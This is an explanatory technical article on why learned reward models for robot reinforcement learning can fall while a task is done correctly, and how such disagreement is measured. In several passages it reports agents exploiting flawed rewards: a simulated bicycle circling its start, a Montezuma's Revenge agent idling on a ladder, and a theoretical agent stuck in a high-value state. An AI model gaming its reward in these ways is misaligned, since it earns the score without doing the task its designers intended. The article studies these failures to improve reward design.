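# Learned rewards that fall while a task is being completed correctly: causes and consequences for policy optimisation

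## What does it mean for a learned reward to fall while the task is going well?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. After each step, the machine receives a number called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. Engineers can write the rule for calculating the reward by hand, but for a task like folding cloth they would have to track many points on the fabric, and a rule that is slightly off tends to produce unintended behaviour. They can instead use a learned reward, which is a score that a trained model calculates from inputs such as camera images of a robot at work.

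Suppose a robot arm grips the handle of a drawer and pulls it fully open in one steady movement. A score that tracked the task would rise from start to finish. On a plot, it would be easy to see if the learned score instead rose, dropped about halfway and rose again, although the drawer never stopped moving outward. The table gives values for six successive states of such a run, A to F, which are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Later sections reuse this example.

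| State | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True progress (share of the drawer's travel) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Learned score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Between C and D the drawer goes from 40% to 60% open while the score falls from 0.55 to 0.35.

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) plots learned rewards for three simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, along runs in which the robot fully succeeds. The rewards were noisy and had many local minima, points where the curve dips and recovers. On two of the three tasks, including the drawer, the reward still peaked where the task was furthest along. Robots trained on the drawer reward learned to open the drawer, so a dip does not always prevent learning. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) also reports large fluctuations in the rewards from three earlier methods, including RL-VLM-F,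 on inserting a peg and sweeping an object into a hole.

### States, rewards and values

A state $s_t$ describes the situation at time step $t$. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks that includes the drawer, the state is a list of 39 numbers that give the gripper's position and how far it is open, the objects' positions and orientations, and the goal's position. An action $a_t$ is what the robot does next, here four numbers: three for the gripper's displacement and one for the torque in its fingers. Training changes the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and the agent (whatever is acting) receives a reward $r_t$. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) treats the reward as a way to specify the outcome without prescribing the behaviour that leads to it.

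Training aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ni and colleagues set it to 0.99, at which a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. The value function is the average return from a given state when the agent follows the policy from there on:

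$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[ R_t \mid s_t = s \right]$$

A reward applies to one step, while a value covers all the reward still to come. Many learned rewards estimate how close the task is to being finished, which makes them more like values, but the training algorithm uses that estimate as the reward at every step.

### Three ways to make a learned reward

**Fitting preference labels.** People usually find it easier to compare two attempts than to grade one. A preference label records such a comparison: which of two images, or two short segments of behaviour, is better. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns these labels into a numerical score. Write $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$ for the two segments and $r_\psi$ for the reward model, with $\psi$ standing for its adjustable parameters. The probability that $\sigma^1$ wins is

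$$P_\psi[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t r_\psi(s^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t r_\psi(s^0_t) + \exp \sum_t r_\psi(s^1_t)}$$

Training adjusts $\psi$ to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\, y \log P_\psi[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] + (1-y) \log P_\psi[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] \,\right]$$

where $y$ is 1 if the labeller preferred $\sigma^1$ and 0 if the labeller preferred $\sigma^0$, and the average runs over all labelled pairs.

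Dividing through by the numerator gives $P = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the winner's total score minus the loser's, so the probability depends only on this difference. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference data can identify only relative rewards. Adding 5 to every score in the table leaves the loss unchanged, but changing the order of the scores does affect it. Someone who correctly compared single images of C and D would prefer D, but the scores in the example trace give D only a 45% chance of winning, and the pair adds about 0.80 to the loss. Swapping the two scores would reduce that to about 0.60. Training therefore acts to reduce the dip, provided that the labels include pairs like this one and are correct.

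A vision-language model (VLM), a pretrained model that takes images and text, can replace the human labeller. Wang and colleagues prompt a VLM to describe two images and compare them against a stated goal such as "to open the drawer", then use a second query to get its choice of the better image. They discard pairs that the VLM labels as no different. They alternate between training the policy and the reward model, and rescore all stored experience after each reward model update. Any plotted reward curve therefore shows the reward model at only one point in training, while the policy learned from a model that kept changing.

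A VLM can also rank several images at once. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had GPT-5.6 Luna order three, four or five images by visible progress and fitted the rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a repeated choice of the best item left:

$$P_\psi[\sigma^{(1)} \succ \dots \succ \sigma^{(K)}] = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp r_\psi(\sigma^{(k)})}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp r_\psi(\sigma^{(j)})}$$

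Here $r_\psi(\sigma)$ is the total score of an item, and with two items the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. With the best ranking size, policies succeeded at the drawer task 86% of the time, compared with 89% and 92% for two methods that used pairs. Katkuri and colleagues also split the same rankings into pairs and fitted those instead. Across three tasks and five random seeds, no difference between the two ways of fitting remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With so few seeds, this is weak evidence that the two are equal, but it gives little reason to expect longer rankings alone to produce a better reward.

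**Predicting progress from demonstrations.** A progress model learns to predict how complete a task is. It needs a target for every frame of its training videos, and the easiest target to obtain is based on elapsed time. In a successful demonstration of length $T$, the frame at time $t$ gets the label $t/T$. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the most common fully automatic source of labels, and note that it works only to the extent that progress tracks elapsed time.

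Other models learn the change between two moments. Like the earlier system VLAC, *Motus2* (2026), a model for dexterous manipulation, gives a segment of length $\Delta t$ that starts at time $t$ the target $\Delta t/(T-t)$, the share of the remaining time that the segment uses up. For a ten-second demonstration split into two-second segments, the targets are 0.20, 0.25, 0.33, 0.50 and 1.00. They grow even if the robot moves at constant speed, because less time remains at each step, and they do not add up to total progress. Segments from failed or irrelevant behaviour get the same number with a minus sign. *Event2Reward* (2026) keeps the elapsed-time labels but adds task events that specify only the direction of change between two moments of a run. If a robot drops the cup it was carrying to a shelf, an annotator can be sure the task has gone backwards without knowing by how much.

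**Reading a score from a frozen VLM.** "Frozen" means that nobody trains the model any further. The usual recipe converts the task description $l$ and the current image $o_t$ into two lists of numbers, $F_L(l)$ and $F_I(o_t)$, and takes the cosine of the angle between them as the reward:

$$r_t = \frac{\langle F_L(l),\, F_I(o_t) \rangle}{\lVert F_L(l) \rVert \, \lVert F_I(o_t) \rVert}$$

In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) computed this similarity for an expert run of a robot opening a door. The curve tracked some of the progress but was noisy and matched the door's actual movement poorly. They concluded that the similarity is too coarse to score single moments of a manipulation task, and used it to compare whole segments instead.

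Asking a VLM directly for a score between 0 and 1 can also produce a poor reward. As a comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to reproduce such scores, and on the drawer task its output stayed at zero for the entire successful run. They suggest this was probably because the VLM had answered 0 for most images during training, so the model could keep its error small by predicting 0 everywhere.

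### What the number stands for

The effect of a drop from 0.55 to 0.35 depends on how the score is turned into a reward. In the simplest case, the agent receives the score of its current state as a reward at every step. When the robot pulls the drawer further and moves from C to D, its reward is then smaller but still positive. Many training set-ups instead use a difference reward, which is the change in score from one state to the next. The step from C to D then gives a reward of -0.20, even though the model and its curve are the same.

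If the model outputs differences directly, as VLAC does, a fall from 0.55 to 0.35 indicates that the drawer is still opening, but by less in the later segment. Only an output below zero indicates that the drawer is closing. Anyone who reads the curve as a state score will mistake the fall for a fault.

If the output is a ranking, the sizes of the numbers are meaningless and the drop means only that D ranks below C. With scores fitted using Bradley–Terry, the gaps translate into odds (a gap of 0.20 means 55 to 45), but the level is arbitrary.

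A success probability instead estimates how the attempt will end. If a drawer is 60% open but the gripper is slipping off the handle, progress has gone up while the chance of finishing has gone down. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) includes a failed run on which the predicted probability rises as the robot nears success, falls when it strays, rises again as it recovers, and drops at the end. The output of Robometer, a progress model, stayed high on the same run after the robot had gone off course. This is a hand-picked example rather than a measured comparison, but it shows how two sensible models can score the same video differently.

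Designers can also use a rule to convert scores into rewards. The raw scores in *RARM* (2026) may jitter from step to step, so the method uses them only to locate the robot along a reference demonstration, and it gives a reward only when that position reaches a new high with enough confidence. A similar rule applied directly to the scores of the example trace would give rewards of 0.20 at B, 0.25 at C, zero at D, 0.05 at E and 0.30 at F. Because of the dip, the agent would still receive no reward for its real advance from C to D.

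### Who decides what counts as progress

Showing that a learned reward fell while the task was going well requires a measure of how far the task has advanced that is independent of that reward. We call this measure task progress. An expert trajectory is a recorded execution that completes the task, whether a person, a script or a trained policy produced it.

In simulation, researchers can choose a quantity that represents task progress and measure it directly. Wang and colleagues use the distance the drawer has opened and, for the other two tasks, the negative of the distance remaining between the ball and the goal or the cube and the hole, so that higher is better. They rescale both progress and reward to run from 0 to 1, so their plots compare the shapes of the curves, not their original levels. These measures can miss necessary steps. While the gripper is still travelling to the handle,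 for example, progress is zero because the drawer has not moved. Wang and colleagues shorten this period by starting the gripper close to the object. They also keep task progress separate from the benchmark's hand-written reward, which for the cube task includes a bonus for grasping the cube, although pushing it is enough to get it into the hole.

Outside simulation, someone has to judge whether the task is going well. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) tested progress labels that people supply themselves. In one demonstration, the arm returned to its starting position between the fourth and fifth steps before completing the task. The human labels showed this reset, which labels based on elapsed time would have missed. Their correlation with a learned reward averaged 0.83, against 0.19 for scalar feedback. But human labels are slow to collect and partly subjective, so many projects use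 elapsed time or a VLM instead. Zhang and colleagues warn that labels from a model inherit that model's errors. A learned reward can then look accurate because the labels used to check it contain the same errors.

Reward inconsistency is a flat, erratic or negative relation between the learned reward and task progress along an expert trajectory. The prompted scores that stayed at zero while the drawer opened are a flat case, and the curves full of local minima are erratic ones. In the example trace, the relation is positive overall but negative from C to D. An inconsistent reward is not necessarily faulty, since a success probability may fall for good reason while the drawer slides outward. A reward that falls when progress falls is consistent, as when the robot briefly lets the drawer slip back before pulling it open.

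## Should a correct reward always rise along an expert trajectory?

A correct reward can stay flat or even fall while an expert completes the task, depending on what quantity it represents. Suppose the shortest route to a goal takes five steps, every step works as intended, and the agent receives a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 before that. The table shows four quantities for an expert who takes this route.

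| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Step cost | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Optimal value before the step (γ = 0.9) | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Optimal advantage of the step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A step penalty also encourages this behaviour. The agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it arrives, so the shortest route earns the highest total reward, even though the reward at each step along it stays the same.

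The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the return that the best possible policy can expect from state $s$. It grows here because the final reward gets closer and the discount factor shrinks it less. The optimal advantage compares an action with the best one available:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. An action's advantage is its $Q^*$ value minus that of the best action in the same state, so it is zero for the best action and negative for every worse one. If the expert stood still for one step in the third state, that step would have an advantage of 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81, or −0.081. The next optimal step would again have an advantage of zero.

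Only the value rises throughout, and only because of discounting. With γ = 1 it would be 1 at all five steps. Likewise, the correct success probability for an expert who never fails is 1 from the first frame to the last. After arrival the value drops to 0 because no reward remains, whereas a progress model should give the finished state its highest score.

### A reward that falls until the last step

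Engineers often add extra reward to guide a learner towards the goal, a practice known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that one form of shaping never changes which policies are best. Potential-based shaping assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

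$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

To see why this is safe, add up the shaped rewards over a run of $T$ steps. Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r'_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the run ends in a terminal state, whose potential must be zero, the term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ disappears. If the run never ends, the same term shrinks to nothing as $T$ grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. It depends on where the agent starts and on nothing the agent does, so it lowers the value of every policy by the same amount:

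$$V'^{\pi}(s) = V^{\pi}(s) - \Phi(s)$$

The ranking of policies is therefore unchanged. Klassen (2016) points out in slides on the theorem that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, because the identity holds for any policy.

The proof does not require the potential to rise as the agent approaches the goal. Take a four-step version of the task with γ = 1, and give the states along the expert's route potentials of 0, −1, −3, −6 and, at the end, 0. The step rewards are now −1, −2 and −3, followed by 7 on arrival (6 from the potential and 1 from the task). The reward falls over the first three steps even though the expert acts correctly throughout, but the total is still 1. An agent that ended the episode at the fourth state would also collect the 6, but its total would be 0, so finishing the task is still better.

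A bad potential slows learning. According to slides from a Brown University (2024) course, a terrible shaping function can waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial Q-values come from the potential. In the four-step task, that second learner would start with a value of −6 for the state right before the goal and would need experience to correct it.

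Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any change that does not take this form can make a bad policy optimal in some task. Klassen's example is a bicycle on a line of positions that leads to a goal worth 100, where each move has a reward of −1. Adding 3 to the reward for every move towards the goal makes a move forward worth 2 and a move back worth −1. The rider can then gain 1 by going forward and back, and can repeat this for ever. Potential-based shaping also subtracts 3 for each move back, so the loop has a total reward of −2, the same as with no shaping. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which this problem occurred. A simulated bicycle, rewarded for driving towards the goal, circled its starting point instead.

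### What a trace can identify

The potentials above were arbitrary, and the argument extends to every possible trace, provided the run never visits a state twice. Working backwards from the last step, you can choose the potential of the state before each step so that the shaped reward for that step takes any value you like. So for any list of numbers, there is a reward that produces that list along the expert's run and has the same optimal policies as the true task. You therefore cannot prove from a trace alone that a reward would train a bad policy, because the rewards for actions the expert did not take matter just as much.

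Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much can be learned about a reward from different kinds of data. They call a reward partially identifiable when several rewards would fit even unlimited data equally well. The table gives some of their results, ignoring rewards for impossible transitions.

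| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Behaviour of a noisy expert who picks better actions more often | Potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average |
| Exact total reward of every complete run | Potential-based shaping with zero potential at the start |
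| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential-based shaping with the same potential at every start state |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of every length | Nothing |

The falling reward of −1, −2, −3 and 7 has zero potential at the start, so comparing complete runs cannot distinguish it from the plain reward of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Comparing fragments would reveal the difference, but the last row depends on strong assumptions. The labeller must judge fragments only by the reward collected in them, make mistakes in exactly the pattern the model assumes, and compare fragments of different lengths.

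Labels on segments of equal length also leave the level of a reward arbitrary. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this can matter in tasks that end on success. If the reward is −1 per step, the best policy heads straight for the goal, but if it is +1, the best policy avoids the goal forever to keep collecting reward. Both rewards are constant from step to step and fit the same labels.

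Conversely, a reward can look wrong and still work. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward model on a small grid in which the agent earns 1 for covering a goal block. The model instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none is. This works with one block, because the agent hides it on arrival. With two blocks, one always stays in view, and the output on reaching a goal fell from about 1 to about 0. Yet policies trained on this reward earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward, because every other state scored slightly below 0 and the goal only had to score higher than the alternatives. Michaud and colleagues add that an object that removed all the goal blocks would break the reward completely, since the agent would learn to seek it out.

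### What preference labels express

A trace is evidence of an error only if we know what the model was supposed to estimate. For rewards fitted to preference labels, this depends on how people choose between two segments of behaviour. The usual formula, given in the previous section, adds up the rewards within each segment and so assumes that people do the same. Researchers have proposed two main alternatives. The last column shows what a model fitted with the usual formula would learn in each case.

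| What people judge | Score of a segment | Expected trace along an optimal run |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$ | That of the task reward, often flat |
| Regret | $\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$ | Flat at zero |
| Reward plus anticipated value | $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$ | Rising, if segments are one step long |

Regret measures how far a segment departs from optimal decisions, so the score in the table is negative regret. Knox and colleagues illustrate regret with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward within the clips, so the first clip has the higher summed reward even though the second has lower regret.

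In a test of the idea on people, fifty participants learned the rules and payoffs of a delivery game on a grid, then gave 1,812 usable preferences between short segments. The regret model predicted these choices with a loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing (lower is better). When two segments differed by a fixed amount of summed reward, the change in value from start to end still correlated with people's choices. The advantage in loss is modest, and someone watching an unfamiliar robot may have a poorer sense of what is optimal than these participants, who had been through a tutorial on the game. Still, the results make it hard to maintain that people judge a segment only by the reward within it.

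*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret but the training algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward, the model learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which the algorithm then uses as a reward. The exact optimal advantage equals the true reward after shaping with $\Phi = V^*$, so using it as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. An agent can then act optimally by picking the action with the highest immediate reward. A reward that stays at zero along every optimal run can therefore be close to ideal for training.

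A learned approximation is riskier, because the best action in each state may not score exactly zero. If the errors give some loop a positive total reward, the agent does best by repeating it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent does best by ending the episode, whether or not it should. In 1,080 runs on small grids, Knox and colleagues compared using the learned advantage as a reward with choosing the action that had the highest learned advantage. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

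Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that interpreting preferences as regret assumes people have correct beliefs about the world. In their example, a robot looks for treasure on a grid and receives a reward of −1 per step. In one segment it makes a short move to the left edge, and in the other it makes a longer move towards the treasure. Someone who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, will prefer the first segment. A learner that assumes regret and knows the real layout can explain this choice only by concluding that the person likes the left edge.

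Marklund and Van Roy instead score a segment by its reward plus the value $V(s_T)$ that the person expects from its final state. The learner estimates reward and value separately, so the mistaken belief affects only the value estimate. Two more recent papers also account for what follows a segment. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a preference model intermediate between those based on summed reward and on regret, in which people may consider the value of the last state and action. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge unfinished reasoning by where they expect it to lead.

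The regret model and the model based on reward plus anticipated value predict the same choices between two segments if the segments start in the same state, the task has no randomness, and the person's value estimates are right. Under those conditions, the two models' scores differ only by the value of the shared starting state. A reward model that scores actions can fit these choices by reproducing advantages, so its reward stays flat along an expert trajectory, whereas one that scores only the state reached, as an image-based reward does, has to reproduce values, so its reward rises.

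### When a perfectly rising reward misleads

A reward that equals value can fail badly even if it rises along an expert trajectory. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state example. The reward is 0 in the common state, −1 in the intermediate state and a large amount $M$ in the goal state. From the common state, an attempt to move to the intermediate state succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$. From the intermediate state, the agent can stay or move to the goal, and from the goal it always returns to the common state. The aim is to maximise the average reward per step, so the best policy always tries to move to the next state.

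The paper's illustration uses $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$, which give the best policy an average reward of about 1.12 per step. If the common state is assigned a value of 0, the intermediate state is worth about 16.8 and the goal about 18.9. A learned reward that output these values would rise at every stage of an expert's run from the common state to the goal.

Under the learned reward, an agent that stays in the intermediate state receives 16.8 at every step. An agent that goes on to the goal receives 18.9 once but then has to spend a long time in the common state, so it averages only about 2.1 per step. The optimal policy for this reward therefore stays in the intermediate state forever, where the true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

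Their theorems show that this is more than a quirk of the numbers:

- Suppose people choose by reward plus anticipated value, and the algorithm assumes summed reward. With unlimited comparisons between single steps from the same state, linked so that they connect all states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant.
- In the three-state task, the best policy for that learned reward always ends up with the true average of −1, as long as $M > (1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2)/(1-\epsilon^2)$. For $\epsilon = 1/15$, any $M$ above about 1.08 is enough.
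- A mixture of reward and value is also dangerous. For any fixed share of value, however small, the policy gets stuck once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$, it gets stuck when value makes up more than about 13% of the mixture.

The last result is probably the most relevant in practice, because the usual method learns some blend of reward and value when segments are longer. However, the result applies only to the three-state task, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture. They expect trouble in tasks where the agent cannot return often to high-reward states but can easily remain in states with high value and low reward. Their best real example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent must climb a ladder on its way to a key. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues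 in 2018, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

Giving the agent the value as a reward at every step causes the damage. When the value is used as a potential instead, the agent receives only the change in value, so staying in the intermediate state adds nothing to the true reward of −1.

### Real setbacks

So far the expert has made no mistakes and had no bad luck, but bad luck alone can make a correct value fall. For example, a robot might succeed in opening a drawer in 80% of attempts. When it closes its gripper on the handle, the grip is firm three times in four, which raises the chance of success to 90%. Otherwise the grip is loose and the chance falls to 50%. A correct success probability is the average of the probabilities that can follow it (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8), so it can rise only if it could also have fallen.

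Half of the runs with a loose grip still succeed, and these successes make up about 16% of all successful runs. In each of them, the correct output drops from 0.8 to 0.5 partway through, even though the recording ends with an open drawer. The optimal advantage does not drop in this way. If closing the gripper was the best action, its advantage is zero whichever grip results.

Human demonstrations also contain mistakes, since an expert trajectory only has to complete the task. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* asked online participants to rate a robot's progress as it made tea. In one video, the robot failed to pick up the stirrer, made the stirring motion without it, and then went back for it. The average rating stayed level or fell slightly during the mistake, then recovered and finished at 94 out of 100, close to the 92 for a flawless run. The ratings also had a correlation of 0.98 with a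 count that added 1 for each part of the task completed and subtracted 1 for backtracking.

The same project collected 40 demonstrations from passers-by, who steered a robot arm to add a topping to ice cream. Some of their detours were mistakes with the controls, while in others they were deliberately testing what the arm could do. On recordings like these, a correct progress score would not climb smoothly through a failed attempt.

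### Which learned rewards ought to rise

A fall in the reward counts as an error only if the model's target rose over the same interval. A progress model's target is completion, so its score should rise whenever the task advances and fall whenever the task is set back. The same standard applies to a reward trained on single images labelled by which is closer to the goal, as in the work of Wang and colleagues, because those labels also compare progress.

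Rewards fitted to longer segments of behaviour are harder to judge because the labels may reflect summed reward, regret or anticipated value. A flat or falling trace does not prove that such a reward is faulty. A more informative test is to try several actions from the same state and check whether the better ones lead to higher total reward over the rest of the run.

Checking a reward that represents a success probability requires restarting the robot many times from each state and counting how often it succeeds. In the example trace, the dip from C to D is correct if about 55% of the attempts from C succeed and only about 35% of those from D do.

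## How is the disagreement measured, and how large is it?

For several years, researchers judged a learned reward by plotting it along an expert trajectory and looking at the curve, as Wang and colleagues did for the drawer task and two others. Each of their noisy curves averages three reward models with different random seeds. If only one of the three has a dip at some point, averaging cuts its depth by about two thirds, so a single model's output may be rougher than the plot.

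Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, call this inspection an eye test and note that earlier papers applied it to only a few selected videos. They proposed a metric that anyone can calculate for any video of a successful run. Several such metrics are now in use, and they can lead to very different judgements of the same trace.

### Comparing the order of the states

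Most of these numbers are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. To calculate it, rank the states by progress, rank them again by learned score, and take the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each state. With $n$ states and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation ρ is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Tied states share their average rank, and ρ is then the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks.

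In the example trace, states A to F rank 1 to 6 by progress. By learned score, they rank 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6, because C scores 0.55 and D only 0.35. C and D are each one place off, so the squared differences add up to 2 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.943.

If the score of C is lowered from 0.55 to 0.36, the scores become 0.10, 0.30, 0.36, 0.35, 0.60, 0.90. The fall from C to D shrinks from 0.20 to 0.01, but ρ is still 0.943 because the order of the states is the same. A difference reward would penalise the correct step from C to D by 0.20 under the original scores but by only 0.01 under the new ones.

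A high ρ shows that a score rises over the run as a whole, but it reveals little about neighbouring steps, especially in longer videos. Suppose a score puts 30 frames in the order 2, 1, 4, 3 and so on up to 30, 29. It falls on 15 of the 29 steps, so a difference reward would be negative more than half the time. Yet every frame is only one place off, so ρ = 1 − 180/26,970 = 0.993. The same pattern over six frames gives 0.829, so values from videos with different numbers of frames are not directly comparable.

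Coarse scores also get a high ρ. A model that divides a 30-frame run into five equal stages and gives every frame in a stage the same score reaches a ρ of 0.98. If the reward were the difference between consecutive scores, it would be zero on 25 of the 29 steps.

### Time order or measured progress

Ma and colleagues needed a measure for real robot videos, which had no measurements of task progress, such as how far a drawer was open. Their value-order correlation (VOC) is the rank correlation between the predicted scores and the time order of the frames. It assumes that an expert makes progress throughout the video. Where a simulator measures task progress directly, researchers can instead calculate the rank correlation (ρ) between the predicted scores and that progress. We call this the progress rank correlation.

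Progress rank correlation and VOC can differ when the drawer slips back during a successful run. Its true progress at six frames might then be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. A perfect progress model would output these numbers, giving a progress rank correlation of 1 but a VOC of 0.943, the same VOC as the faulty score on the smooth run. VOC alone therefore cannot show whether the model or the demonstration is flawed.

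Tasks with repeated motions cause a similar problem. When a robot stirs a pot or wipes a table, frames from different moments can look almost identical, so the model has no unique order to recover. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend VOC for tasks without repeated motions.

A model can also get a perfect VOC without judging the task, by giving each frame a higher score than the one before. A VLM that saw the frames in their original order did roughly this, even on failed runs, which is why Ma and colleagues shuffle the frames first. Playing the video backwards also exposes this behaviour, because the scores will still rise, whereas they should fall if the model is responding to the images.

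Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea to evaluate VLAC, the model that predicts progress between two images. The reversed VOC is positive when the scores fall along the backwards video, as they should. VOC-F1 combines the two measures in a harmonic mean:

$$\text{VOC-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{VOC} \cdot \text{VOC}_{\text{rev}}}{\text{VOC} + \text{VOC}_{\text{rev}}}$$

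A model with a VOC of 0.9 and a reversed VOC of 0.1 scores 0.18, whereas a plain average would give it 0.5. The formula only makes sense if both inputs are positive. For example, a model that counts frames has values of 1 and −1, which make the denominator zero.

VLAC outputs changes, each as a share of the work that remains, so researchers have to combine them into a curve before they can rank the frames. If $v$ is the progress so far and $c$ is the model's output for the next segment, the new progress is

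$$v' = v + (1 - v)\,c$$

For the ten-second demonstration from the first section, the targets of 0.20, 0.25, 0.33, 0.50 and 1.00 then give values that rise steadily: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Ranking the raw outputs would also give a perfect correlation here, but for the wrong reason, since they grow only as a result of less work remaining.

Zhai and colleagues train the model on pairs in both directions, and the two targets differ in size. In a ten-second run, the target is 6/8, or 0.75, for going from second 2 to second 8, and −6/2, or −3, for going from second 8 to second 2. A model could predict one direction well and the other badly, so the reversed test can reveal errors that the forward test misses.

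### Is the model or the demonstration at fault?

Keeping the videos fixed and changing how they are presented to the model can show what causes a low VOC. Ma and colleagues did this with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a VLM that they prompted to estimate the percentage of the task completed in each of 30 frames. On videos from RT-1, a collection of robot demonstrations, the average VOC was 0.74, but it was −0.08 when the VLM scored each image separately. Both results came from the same collection of videos, so the low VOC was due to how the model was queried.

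Another test used 500 human-operated demonstrations of 250 two-armed tasks, such as folding a dress or removing gears from a board. The median VOC was 0.12, and a little over 60% of the VOCs were positive. Adding one example of the same task to the prompt, with its frames labelled by progress, raised the median to 0.37 and the share of positive VOCs to 90%. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from the model rather than the people operating the robot.

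VOC can be used to rate datasets by keeping the model fixed and changing the videos. Ma and colleagues sampled 20 runs from each of 50 public robot datasets and compared the average scores. Datasets of human demonstrations with fairly stable camera positions scored well, including RT-1, Dobb-E (0.53) and Bridge (0.51). QT-Opt, which robots collected with scripted motions and a partly trained policy, scored 0.19. RoboNet, in which robots moved largely at random, scored −0.85.

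DROID, a large dataset of household manipulation, scored −0.01 even though people had operated the robots. Many of its low-scoring videos had poor camera angles, or the arm or object was hidden from view. Such videos can score low even when the demonstration is good and the model can otherwise evaluate the task correctly, because the images do not contain enough information. Earlier work had found that removing DROID from a training mixture improved the resulting policy, which supports the low score.

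RoboNet's average VOC of −0.85 is harder to explain. Ma and colleagues attribute low VOC values like this one to runs without a smooth order in time. But if the order were random, the average should be near zero, and failed runs in another of their experiments did produce VOC values spread evenly over the whole range. An average of −0.85 means that predicted progress fell consistently from the beginning of the videos to the end, so the dataset is worth examining more closely before concluding that its robots were merely aimless.

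### Comparing the sizes of the numbers

The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, compares the actual values instead of their order. If $p_i$ is the reference value at step $i$, $\bar p$ its average and $\hat r_i$ the learned reward, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \hat r_i)^2}{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}$$

The score is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a reward that always equals the average of the reference, and negative for a reward with larger squared errors than that.

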